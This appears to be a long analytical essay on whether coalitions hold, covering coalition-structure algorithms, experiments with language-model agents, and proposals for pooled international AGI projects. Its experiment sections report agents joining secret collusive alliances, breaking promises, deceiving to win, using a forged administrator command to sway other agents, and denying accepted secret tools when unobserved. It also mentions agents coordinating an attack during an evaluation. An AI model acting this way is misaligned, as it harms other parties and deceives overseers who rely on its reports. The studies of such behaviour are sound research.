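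Dynamic programming finds the best partition without examining every partition. It works from the smallest coalitions to the largest, recording the most that the members of each coalition could earn, either together or split into two parts. It has already recorded the most each part can earn, so it doesn't need to consider splits into three or more parts directly. At each step, every agent is in one part, in the other part or outside the coalition, which gives about 3ⁿ steps for n agents. For 20 agents, that is about 3.5 billion steps, while the number of partitions is roughly 15,000 times larger.

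Dynamic programming gives no answer until it finishes. Sandholm and colleagues ask how little of the search is enough to guarantee a partition worth at least a known fraction of the maximum. If no coalition has a negative worth, it is enough to examine the full pool of n participants and every way of splitting it in two, a total of 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions. Every coalition appears in one of these partitions, so no coalition is worth more than the best partition examined. The optimal partition contains at most n coalitions, so the best one examined is worth at least 1/n of the maximum.

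For 20 agents, guaranteeing 5 per cent of the maximum total worth requires examining 524,288 partitions. Examining one more, in which every agent works alone, raises the guarantee to 10 per cent. For n agents, no method can guarantee any fraction of the maximum by examining fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹ partitions, because it might miss the only coalition with a high worth.

Later methods usually do much better than this. *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan, Ramchurn and colleagues, 2014) groups partitions by the sizes of their coalitions. For example, all splits of 20 agents into teams of 12 and 8 form one group. No partition in that group can be worth more than the best team of 12 plus the best team of 8. If this upper limit is below the best result so far, the algorithm discards the whole group. With 27 agents, it took 0.175 per cent as long as the fastest earlier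 method. On standard test problems, it typically found a partition worth more than 90 per cent of the maximum after searching about 0.000002 per cent of the possibilities. It still had to read the worth of every coalition before searching.

*Faster Optimal Coalition Structure Generation via Offline Coalition Selection and Graph-Based Search* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2024) combines the two approaches and reports further large gains in speed, but exact methods still handle only around 30 agents. *A Multiagent Path Search Algorithm for Large-Scale Coalition Structure Generation* (2025), by the same researchers, describes a method that repeatedly splits and merges coalitions and can handle thousands of agents. The method finds good partitions quickly but does not guarantee how close they are to the best.

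### Sharing the work among agents

A self-interested agent has little reason to evaluate a coalition it will never join, and it might misstate that coalition's worth to steer the others towards a partition it prefers. Payne and Riley therefore assign each agent only coalitions it belongs to for evaluation.

If we picture five agents in a circle, their method has each agent evaluate its pair with the next agent and its pair with the agent two places along, which covers all ten pairs exactly once. Similar patterns cover the other coalition sizes, so in total four agents evaluate six coalitions each and one evaluates seven. Each agent can work out its list from its position and the number of agents, without exchanging messages.

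This removes one reason to lie, but an agent can still gain by understating the value of a coalition it belongs to if it would prefer a different one. Sharing divides the work only by the number of agents, while each new agent doubles the number of coalitions, so forty agents would each still have more than 27 billion coalitions to evaluate.

Sandholm and colleagues propose spot checks for agents that share the search for the best partition. A randomly chosen agent repeats another agent's part of the search and collects a penalty from that agent if it finds a better partition than the one reported. If everyone always searched honestly, no agent would gain by checking, so some cheating remains. A larger penalty makes both cheating and checking rarer.

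Agents could also reorganise themselves by simple rules. In *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (Zhu and Han, 2026), coalitions split off members whose average contribution is negative, and two coalitions merge whenever they would earn more together. After finitely many rounds, the agents either reach a partition in which neither rule applies or cycle among partitions with the same total worth. But the final partition may not be stable in the core's sense. For example, neither rule would change the three-lab pool worth 12, because every lab's average contribution is positive and there is no other coalition to merge with.

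### Learning from teams that have already formed

An organiser may know only what some past teams earned. Balcan and colleagues show how to use such a sample to choose a division that is probably stable against most coalitions of the same kind. The organiser finds the payments with the smallest total that give every team in the sample at least what it earned. This total never exceeds the minimum needed to satisfy every coalition. The number of teams required in the sample grows only moderately with the number of agents and the accuracy wanted.

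Suppose the organiser of the pool worth 12 knows what each lab can earn alone, what A and B can earn together, and what A and C can earn together, but not what B and C can earn together. The division (6, 4, 2) adds up to 12 and gives every coalition in this sample at least what it could earn by leaving. But B and C receive 6 between them and could earn 7 by leaving together. The organiser also cannot tell from this sample that the core is empty.

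The guarantee covers only coalitions that resemble those in the sample. If past teams had at most two members, three agents may still gain by leaving together. Groups looking for a profitable exit are also not a random sample of past teams. Even if all coalitions are equally likely to be sampled, a division that satisfies 99 per cent of them still leaves more than 10,000 blocking coalitions among 20 agents, any one of which could break up the pool.

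### Whether difficulty protects a pool

The difficulty of finding a blocking coalition protects a pool less than the hardness results suggest. It might help a pool last, because the members may never find such a coalition. Deng and Papadimitriou start from a related idea, that realistic players have limited resources for reasoning.

Those results concern the worst case. If 1 per cent of coalitions can block a division, an agent that tests coalitions at random will find a blocking one after about 100 attempts on average. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) reports that when worths follow a simple random model, certain methods quickly find a nearly optimal partition with high probability. This result concerns total worth rather than blocking coalitions, and real teams may not fit the model. But it shows that a problem that is hard in the worst case can be manageable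 in typical cases.

Small groups are also easy to check. A hundred agents form only 166,650 pairs and trios, which a computer can test in moments if each group's worth is easy to calculate. Fewer members have to agree before a small group can leave. The difficulty of finding a blocking coalition therefore protects a pool mainly when such coalitions are both rare and large.

More capable agents could weaken even this protection. Faster computers help little with exhaustive search, since a thousandfold increase in speed lets agents check every coalition in a population with only about ten more members. Better search methods help more, because agents need to find only one profitable exit and can easily verify it. Language-model agents may misjudge what a coalition would earn, but these errors could make them leave a stable pool as well as stay in an unstable one.

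The organiser has the harder task of ruling out every blocking coalition. It can use the same search methods as the members and adjust the division whenever it finds one, but if the core is empty, every adjusted division will have a blocking coalition too. An exit fee or a deposit is a more dependable deterrent than the difficulty of the search, because it still deters members who have found a blocking coalition.

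## Experiments with language-model agents

The results so far describe players who know what each coalition is worth and act on that knowledge. Language-model agents may do neither, so researchers have begun placing them in games where they can form groups, bargain and betray one another. The studies measure which groups form, how members split their gains, and whether they keep their promises. None compares a game with an empty core to one with a non-empty core, so they provide only indirect evidence about the theory.

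### Which groups form

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, had six agents sort themselves into teams to answer questions on mathematics, facts and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all 2024 versions. In each round, the agents saw the current teams and said whether they wanted to move, and one of them could move. An episode ended when nobody wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

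The outcome counted as a Nash-stable partition if no single agent wanted to join another team or work alone. To check this, the researchers asked each agent about every alternative three times and took its majority answer. They ran 400 episodes with each of six methods.

| How agents chose their teams | Nash-stable outcomes | Consistency of repeated answers |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | – |
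| Plain question | 41.8% | 64% |
| Greedy rule (join the team with the highest immediate payoff) | 52.1% | 71% |
| Chain of thought (reason step by step first) | 58.4% | 74% |
| Several chains of thought and a majority vote | 62.7% | 79% |
| Guo and colleagues' protocol | 73.2% | 86% |

The protocol requires an agent to compare the teams' abilities, look for gaps and overlaps, estimate each team's value and coordination costs, and then state a preference based on its expected payoff.

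The paper also gives a formula for that payoff. A team's worth is the average of its members' highest scores in each of the three subjects, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × k^1.3 for a team of k agents. Members share the worth equally. The next table applies this formula to the scores Guo and colleagues list for the six agents, a calculation they do not report.

| Team size | Highest average score | Coordination cost | Highest payoff per member |
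|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.91 | −0.04 |

Even the weakest agent gets 0.51 alone, far more than it could get in any team. Every agent therefore does best alone whatever the others do, so the only Nash-stable partition is the one in which all six agents work alone. No group could gain by forming a team instead.

Yet under the protocol the agents ended up in 2.8 teams on average. Six lone agents count as six teams and every other outcome has at least one, so at most 36 per cent of the episodes can have ended with all six agents alone. By the paper's own payoffs, then, about half or more of the outcomes it counts as stable were unstable. The greedy rule's score of 52.1 per cent is also puzzling, because agents following it would always work alone if they could choose to, and every outcome would then be stable.

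The stability check relies on the agents' stated preferences, so an agent that gives the same answer every time can pass even if the answer is wrong. The percentages therefore measure how consistent the agents' preferences are and provide no evidence about the core. This explains why consistency predicts the stability rate almost perfectly across the methods, and perhaps why the rate falls from 82 per cent with four agents to 57 per cent with ten, since more agents have more questions to answer consistently.

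Guo and colleagues conclude that predictability matters more than optimality for keeping teams stable. A narrower reading is that agents with firm but mistaken preferences may stay in a team that all of them would gain by leaving. Such a team would last only until one agent worked out its payoff correctly.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether an agent will join a secret alliance against other players, with payoffs that come from actual play. The experiments use two four-player games: Liar's Bar, a card game of bluffing, and Cleanup, in which players pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a shared river. One agent is offered either a private channel to a partner or strategic hints for the pair. In the standard offer, the agent is told that the tool is secret and unfair to the others. If the agent accepts, it picks a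 partner, who must also agree.

Twelve models were offered two tools, a private channel and hints, in wording that mentioned unfairness. Ten of them accepted both tools at least 98 per cent of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused. When the offer no longer mentioned unfairness, Sonnet 4.5 accepted the private channel every time and the hints 49 per cent of the time. Qwen accepted the private channel 58 per cent of the time and the hints 90 per cent of the time.

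When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints and sought an ally, it chose Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97 per cent of the time. Sonnet refused every invitation, so only 3 per cent of these offers produced an alliance.

Zeng and Rudzicz studied the alliances during play, using four small models. In Liar's Bar, allies with a private channel cut the rate at which they challenged claims from 98 to 31 per cent, and their score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points a game. About 74 per cent of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other. In Cleanup, the outsiders' scores largely stopped growing. An index of equality, on which 1 means equal scores, ended at 0.67 with the private channel and 0.94 without any tool.

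In the majority game, too, a pair can gain at the others' expense, and this makes the game unstable because the excluded player then makes one of the allies a better offer. In these experiments, the excluded agents did not know about the alliance and had no way to bid for its members, so its survival is weak evidence of how stable it would be in open competition.

### How gains are split

Experiments with people provide a baseline for three-player bargaining. Many use a model that David Baron and John Ferejohn published in 1989. A randomly chosen player proposes a division of a prize of 1, and two votes out of three are enough to pass it. If the proposal fails, a proposer is drawn again at random. If delay doesn't shrink the prize, each player can expect 1/3 on average if the proposal fails. The proposer therefore does best to offer 1/3 to one partner, keep 2/3 and give the third player nothing.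 In the laboratory, proposers often leave one player out, but they generally keep less than the model predicts.

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) studied a similar situation with three agents, each told to get the best payoff for the group it represented. One agent chose a single final offer from a list of plans, and all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group received a fallback payoff.

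In the first study, GPT-4.1 played all three roles in 12 games with conflicting interests, playing two versions of each game under each voting rule. Under majority rule, 15 of the 24 offers passed, and all 15 left one group worse off than the fallback. Leaving out one player is also a familiar result when people bargain under majority rule. When an offer needed all three votes, only two passed, although every game included a plan that would have benefited all three groups. Ali notes that a unanimity rule can also delay agreement in three-person experiments with people.

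To find out where agreements fail under unanimity, Ali ran 60 further games with a different model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Before the final offer, the agent most at risk of a loss could publicly request a plan. One game had these payoffs:

| Plan | Proposer | Agent making the request | Third agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
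| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan that would have given it 77 points. The requesting agent, which would have scored 9 points less than under the fallback, voted no, and everyone received the fallback. The proposer got 41 points, though it could have got 57 by offering the other compromise.

The rules did not let agents transfer points to one another. If they had, the rejected plan would have been the best of the four, since it was worth 181 points in total and the requested plan only 169. The proposer could have given the requesting agent 10 points, leaving itself with 67 and the other agent with 43. The earlier numerical examples of the core allow such transfers, so they would often overstate what these agents can agree on.

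In all 60 games, the requesting agent asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer put such a plan to a vote in only six. In 31 games, a second copy of the proposer, which also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, offered one that benefited everyone. All 37 offers that would benefit everyone passed. Each of the other 83 offers would have made the requesting agent lose points, and it voted against all of them.

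The voters reliably protected their groups' interests, but the proposer often failed to choose an offer they would accept. Half the plans in each game benefited everyone, so even with the extra information the proposer did no better than chance. It may also have simply picked a plan marked with a three, without working out how the others would vote. The core rests on the assumption that a group will find any agreement that all its members prefer to their current payoffs. These agents often missed such an agreement even though they could see the full list of plans and one of them had asked for it.

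People and models can also reach similar totals in different ways. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a trading game in which three players each start with ten chips of each colour. Each green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but players privately learn their own values for the other colours. They take turns proposing trades. In the study, 216 people played the game, and language models replayed it from the same starting positions.

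With three colours, people achieved 59 per cent of the highest possible joint gain and language models 62 per cent. GPT-4o made cautious offers that conceded a lot to the other players, and its copies usually accepted them. People made offers that looked fairer, but the other players refused more of them. A purpose-built statistical program reached up to 80 per cent by making self-interested offers, many of which failed. Comparing only the totals would have missed these differences in bargaining. Each trade involved only two players, so the game does not test whether coalitions hold.

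In *Shapley-Coop*, Hua, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to improve the split by having agents reason about the Shapley value. In their simplest test, an escape room, one agent loses 1 by pulling a lever, which lets the other leave and gain 10. Together they gain 9, and neither can gain anything alone, so the Shapley value gives each 4.5, which requires the agent that escapes to transfer 5.5 to the other. Agents running on DeepSeek-V3 always failed without negotiation and succeeded only some of the time with ordinary negotiation. With the full method, they cooperated and split the gain almost equally. However, every split that leaves neither agent with a loss is in this game's core, so the method made the split fairer but no more stable.

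The paper's printed formula for use after a task also has a problem. It averages each agent's contribution to the full group over every possible coalition, but that contribution is the same number each time, so the averaging changes nothing. In the escape room, removing either agent reduces the gain from 9 to zero, so each agent would claim 9, for a total of 18. In the earlier three-lab pool worth 14, the labs would claim 7, 6 and 4, for a total of 17. Since the escape-room agents settled near 4.5 each, either the software uses a different calculation or the agents corrected their claims through negotiation.

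Hua and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated software company. They compared each role's share of the reward with a benchmark range based on its output of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a simple health calculator, the programmer and the reviewer together received 37 per cent of the reward, below their benchmark range of 42 to 65 per cent. If they could have sold the program without the managers, they might have been a blocking coalition. The experiment could not test this because it gave them no way to leave and set no value for what they could earn on their own.

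### Whether promises are kept

An agreed split matters little if the agents do not deliver what they promised. The board game Diplomacy tests whether they do, because its seven players negotiate freely and then submit their moves at the same time, with nothing to enforce a deal. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four models over eight games each. The model under study always played France, mostly against small models. GPT-4o identified the studied model's promises and judged whether that model's next moves broke them.

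| Share of promises broken | Not to attack | To stay out of the way | To attack together | To support another player's units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Mistral Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Kimi K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

All four models broke promises to act much more often than promises to refrain. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models kept the easy promises and broke those that most limited their freedom.

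Incompetence could explain part of the difference. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, and in the wider benchmark the game rejected 6 to 14 per cent of models' orders as invalid. Orders to support another unit were especially error-prone. A model that meant to help an ally but wrote the order incorrectly would be counted as breaking its promise, while one that left its army where it was would automatically keep a promise not to attack. The judge is also imperfect. In a check on 50 messages, GPT-4o's judgements at different settings agreed only moderately well. Whatever the cause, a pool of data or compute depends mainly on promises to contribute, which these agents were worst at keeping.

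Duffy and colleagues also tested whether an isolated player could break up a coalition against it. They set up a position in which the other six powers, all played by Mistral Small, regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave Turkey one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lying improved a power's attitude 11 per cent of the time, and faking an administrator's command that the power supposedly had to obey did so 31 per cent of the time. In cooperative game theory, members leave a coalition because they can do better elsewhere. No division of the gains would remove the danger seen in this experiment, where some powers wavered because of a forged instruction that offered them nothing.

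In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people play against newer models in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players fight for territory, and the first to complete a secret objective wins. Players can make private deals, send troops to help one another and break their word. Forty people played a total of 82 games, with one person against three agents in each game. Agents based on six models then played from the same starting positions.

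| | People | Average agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 41.5% | 22.0% | 44.6% |
| Negotiations that ended in a deal | 83.5% | 94.0% | 96.0% |
| Promises of troops per deal | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Agreements kept | 65.4% | 70.2% | 77.7% |

People gave away less than the average agent, promising troops about a sixth as often, and were more willing to walk away from a negotiation. The paper's introduction gives their rate of deals as 73.5 per cent instead of 83.5. People were significantly less reliable than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the gap between people and the average agent could easily be due to chance, although the abstract describes people as significantly less reliable than the agents.

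O'Neill and colleagues then changed one agent's instructions but not its opponents'. When the agent did not negotiate, its win rate fell from 22.2 to 12.3 per cent, so the alliances were valuable even though nobody could enforce them. Telling the agent to deceive when necessary raised its win rate to 32.7 per cent, while the share of agreements it kept fell from 71 to 62 per cent. But telling it to bargain harder or to seek more help each raised its win rate almost as much, to 30.9 per cent, so an agent could gain without setting out to deceive.

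The benefit of deception might also disappear if every agent tried it, or if the players met again in later games and remembered who had deceived them. Because only one player can win, every alliance has to end, so the game is a better model of the constant-sum races described earlier than of a pool whose members could all gain by staying.

Agents may also misreport what they have done. Zeng and Rudzicz asked four newer models that had each accepted a secret tool whether they had done so. When the observer could see only the public answer, Claude Sonnet 5 always denied it, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes denied it, and Claude Opus 5 never did. When the observer could check the record, almost all the denials disappeared. Sonnet 5 also denied accepting some tools that were fair and open to everyone, so its denials were not always attempts to hide collusion. A pool that has to verify its members'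 conduct would still do better to keep its own logs than to rely on the agents' accounts.

### How far the results carry

Much of the behaviour in these experiments depends on the prompt. Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the unfair hints from 100 to 14 per cent. Instructions also had large effects in the race experiments. The results therefore apply to a model together with its instructions, and an owner can make an agent tougher or more loyal partly by changing those instructions.

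The agents' stakes are also artificial. Qian and colleagues paid people an average of about 12 dollars, most of it from their trades, while an agent's points matter only because its prompt says they do. An agent that controls its owner's money would probably have more detailed instructions and closer supervision. Nobody has shown whether it would keep its promises as often as the agents in experiments do.

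In several studies, copies of one model fill most or all of the roles. Copies may agree more easily because they reason in similar ways, or they may all overlook the same good offer, as Ali's proposers often did. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, all-Claude teams scored 81 per cent on the stability measure and all-GPT-4 teams scored 79 per cent, compared with 73 per cent for mixed teams. All-Llama teams scored only 62 per cent, so identical members do not guarantee consistency.

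In July 2026, many of OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. The agents had a single owner and no earnings to divide, so the incident is weak evidence about whether agents with competing owners could agree on how to divide earnings.

The models tested also become outdated quickly. Guo and colleagues and Qian and colleagues both used models from 2024, and later models do not differ from earlier ones in a consistent direction. GPT-4.1 always accepted the hints that the offer described as unfair, while GPT-5.5 accepted them 28 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 68 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused the unfair private channel, but Claude Opus 5 always accepted it unless the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator.

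A direct test of the core would not be hard to design. Three agents built on different models could bargain over the three-lab pool described earlier, knowing the worth of every coalition and able to sign binding contracts. In some games the full pool would be worth 14, so many divisions would be stable, and in others it would be worth 12, so none would be. If the agents abandoned their agreements just as often at 14 as at 12, the core would predict their behaviour poorly.

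## Concentrated or multipolar: the argument step by step

Whether pools hold together helps determine how many parties control the most advanced AI, as well as how much their members earn. An outcome is concentrated if one developer, government or tightly run group can determine how that AI is built and used, and nobody else can stop them. It is multipolar if several independent parties can each build frontier systems and none can dictate to the rest. Either could follow the arrival of AGI. One possibility listed in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) is that competitors soon catch up with whichever company, country or coalition gets there first.

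Whether pooling concentrates power depends on how many labs join and how they divide power within the pool, as well as on how long the pool lasts. Competition economists measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares. Dividing 1 by this sum gives the number of equal firms that would be just as concentrated. For six equal labs, the number is 6. It falls to about 1.4 if five of them pool and act as one, and to 1 if all six do. But no single lab can direct the pool of six if each has one vote and four votes are needed to act, while a lab with 52 per cent of the votes could direct the pool of five under majority rule.

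| | Power stays dispersed | Power becomes concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| The pool lasts | Many members, none of which controls decisions | Few members, or one that controls the rest |
| The pool breaks up | Several comparable rivals remain | One former member outruns all the others |

### The case that pools are fragile

Developers want a pool largely for the advantage it gives them over other developers, and some members can often gain more of that advantage by pushing another out. A lab that leaves may lose little, because it takes methods, trained engineers and perhaps model weights with it. Each new model changes who is strongest, so a division of the benefits that satisfied everyone at signing soon gives some member a reason to leave. The former members all keep much the same technology and continue as rivals of similar strength. The ease of taking technology out of the pool therefore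 helps break it up and also spreads its power among them.

| Premise | Condition under which it fails |
|---|---|
| Members compete for a large part of the gains | Cooperation itself adds enough, for example by preventing a sufficiently likely disaster |
| Leavers keep most of the pooled capability | Leaving costs a member more than its contributions do |
| Members' relative strength keeps shifting | Payments adjust to the shifts, or today's leader expects to need the pool later |
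| A breakup leaves comparable rivals | One former member can outpace the others combined |

The conclusion depends on the last premise, which is easy to overlook. In the earlier race, where three labs held 7, 2 and 2 units of compute, the strongest lab could win alone, so it would have won the prize if the coalition had broken up.

The premises about leakage and shifting strength are also in tension. If everyone can copy the leader within a few months, the leader gains less by leaving, and a change of leader disrupts the original division less. The argument is therefore strongest when former members keep what they have learned but outsiders cannot easily copy later advances.

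### The case that pools become entrenched

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) put the cost of a frontier training run at $10 million to $100 million and projected $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade if costs kept rising at the same rate. He also noted that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three suppliers. A pool that includes those suppliers can provide chips to its members first. Outsiders then fall further behind with each new generation of chips, which makes leaving the pool less attractive.

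| Premise | Condition under which it fails |
|---|---|
| Larger pools earn more for each member | Outsiders capture the gains, or smaller rivals get similar results with less compute |
| A few inputs are indispensable | A second supplier appears, or buyers have already stocked up |
| Members can keep others out | Outsiders copy the technology, use open-weight models or obtain access through a government |
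| A lasting pool concentrates power | It has many members and none controls its decisions |

Different players control different indispensable inputs. The Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and American companies design them. If each is a veto player, their pool can be stable under many divisions of the gains, including fairly equal ones. Scarce inputs may therefore entrench the pool without making any one member dominant.

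Each argument also depends on all its premises being true. If an argument had four independent premises, each with an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 41 per cent. A pool could last for years and still leave power widely shared, so a weak case for fragility is not a strong case for entrenchment.

### Fear of the next betrayal

Neither argument covers the possibility that members stay together because they distrust one another, as the three politicians in Ray and Vohra's example do. *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, gives a general theory of such groups in politics without strong institutions, as in a military junta.

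Each player in the basic version has a fixed amount of power. Any group with more than half the power of those present can expel everyone else, and the survivors share a fixed prize in proportion to their power. Expelled players get nothing and never return. Players cannot make binding promises, so a majority of the survivors can expel somebody else, and this continues until no majority wants another expulsion. Players care about their final share.

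The solution starts with the smallest groups. A player alone is safe, but in a pair the stronger player expels the weaker. With powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two players outweigh the third, but all three stay because no pair would last. This is the same result as for the politicians with powers of 4, 5 and 6. In general, a group lasts exactly when no smaller group inside it has a majority of its power and would itself last.

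Suppose a player of power 10 joins them. The original three now have 12 of the total power of 22, which is a majority, and they would stay together afterwards, so they expel the newcomer. This raises the share of the player of power 3 from 3/22 of the prize to 3/12. The newcomer cannot win over one or two of the others, because even the strongest two have only 9 between them, so it would outweigh them and expel them next.

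If several majorities would last, the one with the least total power forms, because any two majorities have a member in common and that member gets a larger share in the weaker one. Being strong can therefore be a handicap, as the results for different newcomers show.

| Newcomer's power | Who rules | Newcomer's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | The newcomer with 3 and 4; they expel 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 3, 4 and 5 | 0% |
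| 13 | The newcomer alone | 100% |

A player with power 10 would gain by permanently giving up 6.5 of that power. A growing lab might face a similar danger while it is large enough to threaten the others but too small to beat them all.

When players have nearly equal power, the only stable group sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, each twice the previous size plus one. Three players can outvote the rest of a group of four, five or six, but not of seven. If frontier labs were in this position, a group of five would shrink to three, while a group of seven would stay together. Adding a member to a stable group can therefore destabilise it, and adding a few more can make it stable again.

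### When fear stops working

The majority game has the opposite result for powers 3, 4 and 5 because it allows a departing pair to make a binding agreement. With such an agreement, the players with powers 3 and 4 could expel the player with 5 and keep 3/7 and 4/7 of the prize, instead of 3/12 and 4/12. Reliable contracts can therefore remove the fear that kept the three together.

Players also have less fear of being expelled next if expelled players survive. Suppose 4 and 5 push out 3, which survives on its own. If 5 later turns on 4, 4 can bring 3 back, and together they outweigh 5. Knowing this, 4 has less reason to refuse the first expulsion. A lab that loses its place in a pool usually keeps its staff, customers and some of its technology, so the theory fits control of a shared project better than competition in a market.

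Impatience can also make a player break a stable coalition. The player of power 3 gets a quarter of the prize each year by staying. If it helped player 4 expel player 5, it would get 3/7 each year until player 4 expelled it too. If that happened after one year, it would accept only if it valued next year's income at less than 42 per cent of this year's. If it expected to last five years, the threshold would rise to 84 per cent. A lab short of cash might therefore join an alliance even if it expects to be expelled later.

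Finally, power may change over time. Suppose everyone knows that player 5 will grow to a power of 8 next year and will then be able to expel both the others. Player 3 will lose its place whatever it does, so the threat of expulsion no longer deters it from helping player 4 expel player 5, and it gains this year by doing so. Player 4 then expels player 3 and rules alone. The balance collapses before player 5 has grown. Player 5 could prevent this by promising not to grow, but the model rules out such promises. Labs might come closer to making such a promise by accepting a verifiable limit on their compute.

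### Intelsat and its AI successor

Several proposals would place frontier AI development in a joint project. The stability of such a project depends on who could leave, what they would take with them and who is excluded. The best-documented model is Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that built a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the US, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded it in 1964. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they negotiated because they lacked the technology.

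The US began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and its share could never fall below 50.5. Important decisions needed another 12.5 points from other members, which required some European votes. For certain decisions, this requirement dropped to 8.5 points after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so European members could delay those decisions but could not block them on their own.

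American control then declined. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the US vote at 40 per cent and included a procedure for setting up separate systems. Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for over a decade, but it later faced competition from regional systems and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001, after 37 years as a pool. The US had accepted temporary terms partly because it expected its technological lead to shrink. A government that expected its lead in AI to grow would have less reason to promise its allies more votes later.

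Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research organisation describes as work in progress, adapts this model. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus countries essential to chip-making, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project unless the project permitted it. Non-members that refrained from such training would receive a share of the equity and access to some models. Those that kept training would lose all AI-related trade.

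The US would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and votes would be proportional to equity, so it could make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. With nine founders, any four allies could block such a decision. But the draft treaty in the proposal's appendix requires only two thirds of the votes. Companies and other non-founders could buy up to 23 per cent of the equity, but companies could not vote. If companies bought the full 23 per cent and their shares were not counted, the US would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds. The allies could then block a major decision only if the treaty also required two thirds of the founders to agree, which the draft does not.

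Voting rules would not help much if the US seized the project after it had built AGI, since half the data centres would be in the US. Forethought therefore proposes kill switches that all the founders' leaders could use. It also proposes dividing the encrypted weights among the founders so that using them would require the consent of two thirds.

Both measures would reduce what the US could take with it. But if each founder could shut down the data centres on its own, all of them would be veto players, and even the smallest could threaten a shutdown to win concessions. Requiring several founders to act together would limit this threat but also make a seizure harder to stop in time.

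### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies, organised somewhat like the programme that developed the F-35 fighter. The clusters would be in the US, and the US government would probably make the final decisions. Allies and companies could negotiate terms before joining, raise objections later and withdraw if dissatisfied.

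An ally that left the pool could withhold future money, engineers and chip-making equipment, but the US would keep the clusters already built and the models already trained. Forethought notes that the US could stop depending on allies if it developed its own chip industry or acquired enough chips to build AGI. An agreement that satisfied the allies at the start could therefore become much less favourable to them, even if the pool lasted.

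The allies would have more leverage if they could build a rival project together. Suppose the US and its allies could earn 100 together, while the US could earn 60 alone and the allies 10 without it. The US then gets between 60 and 90 in any core division. If the allies could earn 25 from a rival project, and withholding their supplies cut what the US could earn alone to 45, the US would get between 45 and 75. Belfield mentions such a rival, which would combine Dutch and East Asian chip-making, British and Canadian talent, and cheap energy from several countries. He considers it a second-best option and doubts that East Asian allies would risk losing American military protection.

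*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) is more optimistic, arguing that a partnership of "AI bridge powers" could produce frontier models. But the Paris Peace Forum's summary of the *Blueprint* (2025) puts the US share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the EU's at 5, which leaves only about a tenth for everyone outside the US and China. Leicht, a self-described critic of such projects, concedes in *The Moonshot* that there is now more evidence for the worst case that motivates them, in which frontier AI is vital and the US is unreliable.

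In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, Leicht prefers that middle powers offer data centres and other inputs in exchange for access to American models. Chatham House similarly says a country could gain influence by becoming indispensable in one part of the supply chain. The risk is that the US stops needing the input. On LessWrong, eva b calls it the "Vassal's Wager" when a country allies with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will respect its sovereignty after winning.

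Belfield's project would begin with a pilot and might later absorb its competitors. It would not ban private training, but chip makers could sell their newest chips first, or even exclusively, to the project. Private developers could join it, build smaller models or adapt the ones it produced. Belfield acknowledges that this could reduce frontier projects "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one". China would stay outside and, if it could not catch up, would have to accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten coercion. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also expects a successful national project to absorb friendly projects and block adversaries.

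### A CERN for AI

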